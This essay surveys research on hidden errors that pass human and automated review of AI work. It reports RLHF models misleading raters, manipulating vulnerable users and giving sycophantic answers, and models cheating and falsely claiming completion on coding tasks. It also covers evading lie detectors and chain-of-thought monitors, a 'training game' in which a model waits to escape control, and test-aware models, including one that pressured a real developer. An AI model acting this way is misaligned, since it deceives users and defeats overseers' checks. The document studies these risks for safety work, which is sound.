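The gap between appearance and value would also disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, because she would then mark down a silent log by the right amount. That is unrealistic, but a rater who learned from audits that silent logs often hide failures would come closer to it. Lang and colleagues instead gave the training algorithm a correct description of the rater's beliefs. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. A successful installation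 looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the algorithm could not infer from the rater's choices how much she would mind the hiding.

### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to see. It used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs for problems from the APPS collection. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

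| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | False acceptances before RLHF | False acceptances after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. Each rate rose by about 60% relative to its starting level. The models hardly became more accurate, so approval rose mainly because people accepted more wrong work. Wen and colleagues counted false acceptances only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The raters also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

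The programming experiment shows how this could happen. Most people check a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed a rater's first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read. In one example, the rater accepted only the trained model's program, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

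When the researchers trained on full correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### Was the experiment realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argued that serious bugs may explain much of the result. The stories in QuALITY are about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but the training code cut them off after 482. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model saw only the question, the possible answers and the argument, so without the story it had no way to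 recognise the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

A repeat of the experiment used the general reward model, a newer model and the full stories, and the newer model reasoned before answering. This time, training on the reward model's approval raised both the reward and the model's accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. Accuracy had not improved in the original setup.

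The critics did not repeat the part with human raters, so we don't know whether people would have found the improved model's remaining errors easier or harder to spot. They also reintroduced the missing text problem in their new setup. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing but, unlike in the original experiment, did not decline as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, since the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too.

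Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies cut long texts during training. They described their work as a "model organism", an artificial case that researchers build to study a problem. The critics pointed out that the paper mentions none of these choices and presents its setup as standard practice. A commenter added that later papers have cited the paper as a natural example.

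I think the critics are right that the QuALITY result is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about reviewers who lack the information they need. A wrong answer with a good argument is a harm that a reward model without the story cannot detect. But the model being trained usually lacked the information too, so it could not have learned to answer honestly and correctly. In contrast, a coding model that leaves out an access check generally could have included one.

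The programming experiment is closer to that situation, because the model usually saw the whole problem while the reward depended on only two simple tests. But its code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The experiment therefore remains the better evidence that a weak reviewer can teach a model to make mistakes that are harder to see, though it involves one small model and ten student raters.

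### Training on users' approval

The critics accept that training for human approval can give models an incentive to mislead people. They distinguish between paid raters, who follow instructions and may have time to check, and ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up button after a conversation. One critic, Micah Carroll, had already studied users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on the approval of simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

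Such a small group can be enough because the effect of selection compounds with each round of training. A model can respond differently to different users, so selection works separately within each group. Suppose 1% of replies to every user are manipulative at first. Vulnerable users approve of manipulative replies twice as often as honest ones, and everyone else approves of them half as often. After five rounds of training on approved replies, 24% of the replies to vulnerable users are manipulative, compared with 0.03% for everyone else. Across all users, the rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%, so a company that checked random conversations would conclude that training had halved the problem.

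Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, can spread in a similar way. A user who believes something false can't see that an answer confirming it is a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model trained on such choices can learn to score agreement highly, and how training against that reward model then makes agreement with false claims more common.

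Some harms that nobody can see in a single output become visible across many. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Each flattering reply may have pleased the person who received it, but the pattern was clear enough for the company to act on.

Misleading language can also increase while people become more satisfied. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several sets of tasks. Afterwards, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its responses, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and more often misled people with statements that were literally true. Checking a claim or noticing what a true statement leaves out takes knowledge that the person reading the response may not have.

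### The errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Some AI companies hope AI agents will do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could go badly wrong even if the agents have no hidden goals. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment. Training on human feedback teaches agents to produce research that looks correct to human judges, so on tasks where those judges are systematically mistaken, the errors that remain will be ones people tend not to notice.

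This conclusion combines claims that need separate evidence. Like review, training can remove visible errors and leave mostly hidden ones without adding more. Training increases hidden errors only if it also turns visible errors into hidden ones or favours reports that contain hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen, and that reviewed AI research might contain more errors than comparable human research.

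They also give reasons to expect trouble that don't depend on training for approval. An AI agent may make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, in an experiment on whether another model behaves deceptively, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to that model that it is being tested. Agents that share the same training may also repeat one another's mistakes. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe provide much less reassurance if they all rest on the same false assumption, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

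Even after training, current models still make many mistakes that are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. The researchers expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a hidden error gets through. If an invoice page leaks, a customer will probably complain eventually, and the company can add access checks to its tests and training data. Researchers in most sciences correct mistakes in a similar way, through later experiments and practical failures. But if a safety assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, the first clear sign of the error may be the harm the model does once people use it.

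## Discarding whole models that fail a safety test

A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in a newly trained model can discard the model and train another, or keep it and train it further until it passes the safety test. Both methods reject visible failures and end with a model that passes, but the chance that this model is safe can differ greatly between them.

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The hidden harm here is misalignment that the test misses.

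### Discarding models or training them to pass

In a March 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Matt MacDermott compared the two responses with a hypothetical example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce aligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the developer picks ideas at random and discards every model that fails, Bayes' rule applies as it did to the invoice pages. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Another 90 pass from the 900 misaligned models, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

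MacDermott then supposed that, during training, the developer penalises the model for failing the test. He assumed the test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make the small change needed to pass without changing the model's goals. Nearly every model would pass, but only about 10% would be aligned, the same share as with no test. MacDermott offered this second result as a judgement, since nobody can be sure what path training will take.

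He illustrated the difference with an example in which Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Their test is whether a person can translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street until one of them can do it, and that person does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to see it gets the translation from ChatGPT.

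The table divides the misaligned models in MacDermott's example into those that fail the test and those that pass it.

| | Aligned | Misaligned, and the test catches it | Misaligned, and the test misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models before the test | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| After discarding those that fail | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| After training models to pass | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Discarding models that fail the test raises the share with hidden misalignment from 9% of all models to 50% of those that pass. No filter with an 18% acceptance rate could raise it further, because every model with hidden misalignment already passes. The developer is still much better off, since the total share of misaligned models falls from 90% to 50%. Training models to pass instead leaves the total at 90% and hides all of the misalignment.

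MacDermott wanted developers to reserve the misalignment detector for validation, using it to judge finished models rather than to train them. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop building AI or train against the detector.

He conceded that validation achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, so about 2% of passing models are aligned. Several independent tests could make up for one weak test, but the developer would have to train more models. If aligned models always pass and half of the misaligned ones pass each test, the developer would need seven tests to make a passing model more likely aligned than not, and would have to train about 56 models to find one that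 passes all seven.

### How many failing models does training repair?

The 10% figure for training holds only if training aligns none of the models that would have failed. If training aligned half of them and only taught the other half to pass, about 50% of all models would be aligned. This is the same share as discarding failures produces, and the developer would need to train only one model.

A commenter on the same forum argued that training on a test is neither always worse nor always better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. Training on the test usually makes it less informative, which lowers that ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models. In MacDermott's example, the starting odds are 1:9 and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds.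 If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 25% and lowered the ratio to 3, the odds would again be even.

According to the reply, training on a test should help most early on, when a model is too weak to fake the right answers and its values may still be forming. Some tests of character work on children but not on adults for similar reasons. Training on other tests could reduce the number of aligned models. For example, if the developer rewards models for confessing to few mistakes, a mostly aligned model would lose reward by admitting its small faults, while a misaligned model could avoid the loss by never admitting anything.

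Cost can also limit the number of attempts. The reply describes a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion on each training run and is willing to discard only a few models. If the developer in MacDermott's example makes three attempts, there is a 55% chance that all three models fail. It must then give up or release a failed model, and only about 1% of failed models are aligned.

Even a test left out of training may not be fully independent of it. The internet text that models learn from may describe similar tests, and ordinary training for honest and helpful answers rewards much of the behaviour that a safety test looks for. Misaligned models may therefore already be able to pass the test, in which case the 90% failure rate is too optimistic.

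### When training ideas fail together

MacDermott's 50% is also based on the assumption that attempts are independent. In practice, ideas come from researchers who read one another's work, and developers apply them to similar models trained on similar data. A commenter on MacDermott's post thought that a lot of ideas would work if alignment is easy, and basically none if it is hard.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no idea works and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned one only about 35% of the time, which is the average of the two cases. If 20% of ideas work, 69% of passing models are aligned. If no idea works, none are, but the developer still eventually gets a passing model because one misaligned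 model in ten passes.

Models fail 90% of the time if no idea works and 74% of the time if at least one does, so each failure makes it more likely that none works. A late pass is therefore weaker evidence than an early one, as with tasks of varying difficulty.

| Attempt that passes | Chance, before that attempt, that no idea works | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
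| 2 | 55% | 47% |
| 5 | 69% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 21% |
| 20 | 98% | 4% |

A limit on attempts helps here too. A developer that stops after three failures releases an aligned model 21% of the time and a misaligned one 23% of the time, and otherwise releases nothing. Without a limit, it releases an aligned model 35% of the time and a misaligned one 65% of the time. The extra attempts add about three misaligned models for every aligned one.

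MacDermott accepted the point about correlation, but he still thought testing would help because he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy. The numbers partly support him, since 35% is well above the 10% that the developer would get without a test.

Similarity between models can also be a reason to trust a new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected. One of its four grounds is experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is relevant only because models from one company have a lot in common. But that experience would have looked just as good if the earlier models had a flaw that the company's tests cannot detect. The other grounds are the company's experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and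 its assessment of their alignment. On each ground alone, Anthropic calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four grounds can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all share the same weakness.

### Learning from a failed model

Developers rarely choose their next idea at random. They study why a model failed and change the training in response, so the test results affect how later models are trained. MacDermott acknowledged that machine learning usually works this way, and that researchers generally want the highest validation score they can get, not just a pass. He still considered this process much closer to random trial than to training on the test. He wrote that researchers can fit their models too closely to a validation set, but that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test.

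One reason may be that filtering can raise the share of undetected misaligned models only by a limited amount. Suppose one training idea in 10,000 produces a misaligned model that passes every test. If 18% of all models pass, discarding the rest can raise the share of such models to at most one in 1,800. Training against the test has no such limit, because each of its many small updates can move a model towards passing. A team that redesigns its training after each failure falls somewhere in between, because it makes far fewer changes than training does but chooses them with the test result in mind.

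The main uncertainty is what those changes achieve. Suppose that after a failure, one change in ten removes the misalignment, three in ten remove only the behaviour that the test measures, and the rest leave the model failing. About a quarter of the models that pass after a change are then aligned, which is half the share that random retrying would give. If instead three changes in ten remove the misalignment and one in ten removes only the measured behaviour, the share is about three quarters.

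The reply to MacDermott was hopeful about such learning and recommended running a good test on models the developer never intends to release, to find out which training ideas to drop. In the example with two equally likely cases, ten failures in a row would be a strong reason to abandon the whole list and look for a different kind of idea, but a developer that only waits for a pass would ignore that evidence.

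### Penalising warning signs

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives reasons to think that training against visible misbehaviour would fix few models, at least once models are very capable. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex largely on human ratings. Alex is capable enough to do scientific research, so it understands that it is a model in training and can predict the mistakes its raters tend to make. When the raters hold a false belief, Alex gets higher ratings by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Its best overall strategy is to do whatever the raters will score highly, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

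Magma takes some obvious precautions. It hires more thoughtful raters, sets up artificial situations that tempt Alex to misbehave, and penalises bad behaviour that it had rewarded by mistake. Cotra expects these steps to eliminate most everyday problems, such as prejudiced remarks or the accidental deletion of a codebase. But she thinks Alex would still play the training game, because it could earn more reward by learning what the better raters overlook and which situations are artificial. Even if Magma somehow removed every situation in which dishonesty earns more reward, honesty would only earn the same reward as playing the game, so the rewards would not favour it.

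Cotra applies similar reasoning to warning signs. If Magma penalised some copies of Alex for clumsy attempts to escape human control, Alex might learn never to try, or it might learn to wait until an attempt would succeed. Alex would behave the same way in either case as long as any attempt would fail, so Magma could not tell which lesson it had learned. Cotra thinks such penalties would probably teach Alex to wait.

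If Magma instead discarded every model that made such an attempt, it would not teach any model to wait. But models that were already patient would still pass, and Magma could not distinguish them from aligned models by watching for attempts.

Cotra's argument is a thought experiment that depends on training producing a model that cares about reward, or about another goal that reward helps it achieve. Some people she spoke to suggested that honesty might be a simpler strategy for training to find, even if it earned slightly less reward. She was not persuaded, and thought it dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model yet weak enough to leave it with a strategy that predictably earns less reward.

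Experiments at Anthropic suggest that the choice of training material makes a large difference. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases similar to those in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits did not, as one would expect if training had mostly taught them to pass the test. The test scores alone would not have revealed that the improvement failed to carry over. When the researchers instead trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

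### Lie detectors in training

A detector can influence training less directly, by helping people decide which outputs to reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this makes a model honest and when it leads the model to tell lies the detector misses. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks an assistant about information it has. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts.

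The researchers trained a lie detector on the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using accurate labels for 5% of the examples. They then simulated raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it, scoring an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They trained the model on these preferences in one of two ways. In the first, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question and learned from their scores. In the second, it learned only from the existing pairs of answers, so it had little chance to discover new ways of scoring well.

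| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from existing pairs | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. When the model learned from existing pairs instead, lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and increased only gradually as the detector became weaker.

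Under this scoring, if the detector catches a share t of lies and the model cannot influence which ones, a lie earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which beats the 1 point for honesty only when t is less than a third. Models trained by reinforcement learning began to lie at a detection rate about twice that, so they must have learned to tell lies that the detector was likely to miss. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the lying models evaded the detector used in their training almost every time.

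The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

The simulated raters already preferred undetected lies, so without a detector every lie would have been rewarded. The experiment therefore does not show that adding a detector makes a model lie more. A weak detector failed to remove the incentive to lie, and the lies that remained were mostly ones it could not detect. The results suggest that MacDermott's pessimism about training is right when the test is easy to circumvent and wrong when it is accurate enough, and the developer would have to know in advance which kind of test it has.

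The 70–75% threshold may also differ in other settings. The study used one dataset, simulated raters, and models already trained for honesty. Tests on three model sizes showed no clear trend. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to work better on larger models, but they also expect those models to learn from fewer examples of undetected lies. With a more powerful reward model, lying was generally more common at the same detection rate.

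The contrast between two other experiments fits the idea that selecting with a detector is safer than training against it, though the experiments differ in many other ways. Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Papadatos and Freedman used a sycophancy detector within a best-of-n method, and sycophancy fell.

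*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a later paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, suggests that training a model's reasoning does not always make it harder to monitor. The reasoning can become harder to monitor when its reward conflicts with the reward for the final answer. Cundy and Gleave's experiment had this conflict by design, because the raters liked lies and the detector penalised them.

### Models that recognise tests

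A test can lose its value even if the developer never trains on it, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, this would make MacDermott's filter useless. Suppose misaligned models suspect they are being tested in 96% of tests, and behave well whenever they do. Only 3.6% of them would then fail, instead of 90%. If aligned models still passed 90% of the time, about 9% of the passing models would be aligned, slightly less than the 10% the developer started with.

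Running more tests could help, since a model that fails to recognise a random 4% of tests has a 98% chance of missing at least one out of 100. But adding more scenarios of one kind will not catch a model that recognises every scenario of that kind as a test.

However, a model that suspects it is being tested gives the developer false reassurance only if it suspects a test less often in ordinary use and behaves differently when it suspects one. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic had a judge model review readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how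 the awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

It can apparently make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the AI Security Institute, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

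Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a failed test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nobody real was involved. The July incident supports this, because the model reasoned the same way when the people were real. A developer who excused the failure on those grounds would falsely accept a model it had seen fail.

Improved results are just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, in which case the developer has repaired the fault. Or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated, in which case the fault may still be there but no longer show up in the test.

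One response is to stop relying on the test alone. Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), argues in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that developers need to establish four separate claims before they can safely continue building frontier AI. These are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong evaluations find no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it while the company used it internally, and that the company can detect reasoning about subversion if it occurs. Passing a test supports only the second claim, and supports it less if the first is false. The last claim may also be getting harder to establish. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let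 people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

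## Finding and limiting the harms that pass review

A rejection rate measures how often reviewers notice something wrong, so it can fall without the work improving. Suppose the engineer's company rejected 30% of AI-written pages last year and only 10% this year. The model may now make fewer mistakes, or it may have started to ignore error messages, so that pages that would once have crashed now load with some invoices missing.

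Suppose 2% of pages had a hidden harm last year and reviewers accept all such pages. If the improvement is real, 2 of every 90 accepted pages now have a hidden harm, or about 2%. If the model's visible failures have only become hidden ones, 22 of every 90 do, or 24%. The rejection records are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking accepted pages with a method that can reveal what the reviewers missed.

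### Auditing accepted work

An auditor takes a random sample of accepted outputs and inspects each one more thoroughly than the reviewers did. A security specialist might spend an hour on each invoice page, logging in as one customer and trying to open another's invoices.

Suppose she audits 300 pages and finds no harm. If 1% of accepted pages were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean audits is about 3/n. Showing that a harm affects fewer than one page in 10,000 would take about 30,000 audits, or fifteen years of her work.

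This limit assumes that the audit detects every harm present. If it detects only half of them, the limit is 2%, and if it detects one in ten, the limit is 10%. If it can't detect the harm at all, 300 clean audits set no limit on how often the harm occurs.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) says that studies that actively look for adverse effects or use checklists report substantially more of them than studies with passive or less focused methods. A company that waits for customers to complain is using a passive method, so it may miss harms that an active search would find.

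The sample also has to be random. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking pages will probably find more harms per hour, but she can't estimate the overall rate from those pages.

To find out whether review made hidden harm more common, the specialist must also audit pages from before review. In the earlier example where harmful attempts passed 90% of the time, the rate of hidden harm rose from 2% to 3.6%. She would need to audit about 1,700 pages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

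*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit of accepted work at OpenAI. The researchers used CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes, to check answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated answers marked "flawless" without a critic, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

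The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, it would have exposed problems in 6% of the whole set, the same as the second person. Even then, it would have saved people from rereading the other three quarters.

### Two reviewers and planted faults

A company can also estimate how many faults its reviewers missed from the overlap between their findings. Suppose two reviewers read the same code independently. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found ten of the first reviewer's 20, so she seems to find about half of what is there. Her 15 faults would then be half of the total, which makes about 30. Together the two found 25, so about five remain. The general formula is

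total faults ≈ (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that software testers apply it to individual programs.

The estimate leaves out faults that neither reviewer can see. If the code contained another 20 of those, the reviewers' lists and the estimate of 30 would not change.

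The estimate is also too low when some faults are easier to find than others. For example, there might be 20 easy faults that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer would then find 20 faults on average, and about 16.4 of them would be on both lists. The formula would give about 24, but the true number is 40. If the reviewers specialise, with one looking mainly for security flaws and the other for wrong totals, their lists barely overlap and the estimate is far too high.

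Running one AI reviewer twice is a poor substitute for two independent reviewers. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran four AI code-review systems three times on each of eight test cases with a planted defect. In 21 of the 32 combinations of system and case, either all three runs found the defect or none did. Independent runs with the same success rates would have produced about 14 such combinations. Repeated runs tend to miss the same defects, so their findings overlap heavily, and an estimate of remaining faults based on that overlap is too low.

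Planting faults gives a more direct measure. If a company plants 20 faults and the reviewer finds 16, she misses 20% of faults like those. If she also finds eight genuine faults, there were probably about ten, provided that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones. (Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the page goes live.)

Planted and natural faults can differ a lot. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code and to check that an AI critic sometimes missed them. People found these bugs harder to spot than a set of natural bugs that raters had already caught. Neither set represents natural bugs that nobody has caught.

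How much the difference between planted and natural errors matters can depend on the reviewer. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 naturally occurring spreadsheet errors, about the same rate as in studies with planted errors. Auditing software usefully flagged these errors in only five of 970 opportunities. One likely reason is that 84% of the errors were mistakes in planning the spreadsheet rather than slips in carrying out the plan. A tester who planted only the kinds of error the software looks for would probably have rated it much higher.

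When the reviewer is an AI model, the tester shouldn't tell it how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that telling GPT-5.4 how many errors a text contained raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99, while its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

### Keeping one check out of the decision

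When an audit finds that pages lack access checks, the company should usually add a test for them to the review, so that reviewers can see the problem. But every accepted page will then pass that test, so the company can no longer use it to measure what gets through. If the results also guide revision or training, the model may learn to pass the test without removing the harm. The company therefore needs another check that it doesn't use to accept or reject pages.

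Even a separate check becomes less reliable if people keep adjusting their work to its results. A man who knows none of the answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions can still score well if he may hand in as many sheets of random guesses as he likes and learns each sheet's score. He reverses every answer on the sheets that score below 50, then answers each question by majority vote among all his sheets. His combined answers score about 79 with 100 sheets and about 96 with 500, but he would still score about 50 on a new test.

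*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how much a developer can reuse a holdout, a set of data kept back for testing. Suppose that any model chosen in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading result on the holdout. After ten pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer could have seen any of 2^10, or 1,024, sequences of verdicts, and might have built a different model in response to each. The chance that the next result is misleading is then at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. After 20 verdicts, the same calculation gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

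A check stays reliable for more uses if it reveals less each time. If at most one of the ten verdicts was a failure, only 11 sequences were possible, and the limit is 11 in a million. Dwork and colleagues used this idea to design an algorithm that compares the developer's own result with the holdout result. If the two agree, the algorithm confirms only that they do. If they disagree, it returns a figure with random noise added.

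These guarantees cover only accidents of the particular sample, so they don't help if the check measures the wrong thing. A test that looks for a function named "check_access" would pass a page where that function does nothing, no matter how many fresh pages the company tried the test on.

AI developers now optimize heavily against some of their safety tests. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that each tried to fix one alignment failure in another model, repeatedly training it for about 30 minutes at a time to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The company considered this comparatively safe to automate because success is measured by an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. But repeated optimization can make a benchmark less reliable, so the fixes also need testing on checks that the agents never consulted. Anthropic describes such evaluations as only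 proxies for real-world misalignment.

A developer can also build a test after training ends, so the test cannot have influenced the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as amended six days after publication, identifies which alignment evaluations the company built after training. The amendment adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Help from AI critics

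A better reviewer makes some hidden harms visible. When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs, it caught far more of them than experienced contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often. Contractors who started from its comments and removed the bad ones wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews included fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's but were no more thorough.

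Later work applies critics to coding agents as well as to people. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), advice from small trained critics raised six agents' solve rates on software issues by 5.6–16.0%. An issue counted as solved if the fix passed tests, so the result does not show whether hidden faults became rarer.

AI help can also make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people choosing among up to three answers suggested by Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. The suggestions improved accuracy on questions that Sonnet got right,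 so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it).

With the same help, the share of detailed unsafe plans that people failed to recognise rose from 10.3% to 18.8%. Someone looking only at overall accuracy would have missed this increase. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the help caused these changes.

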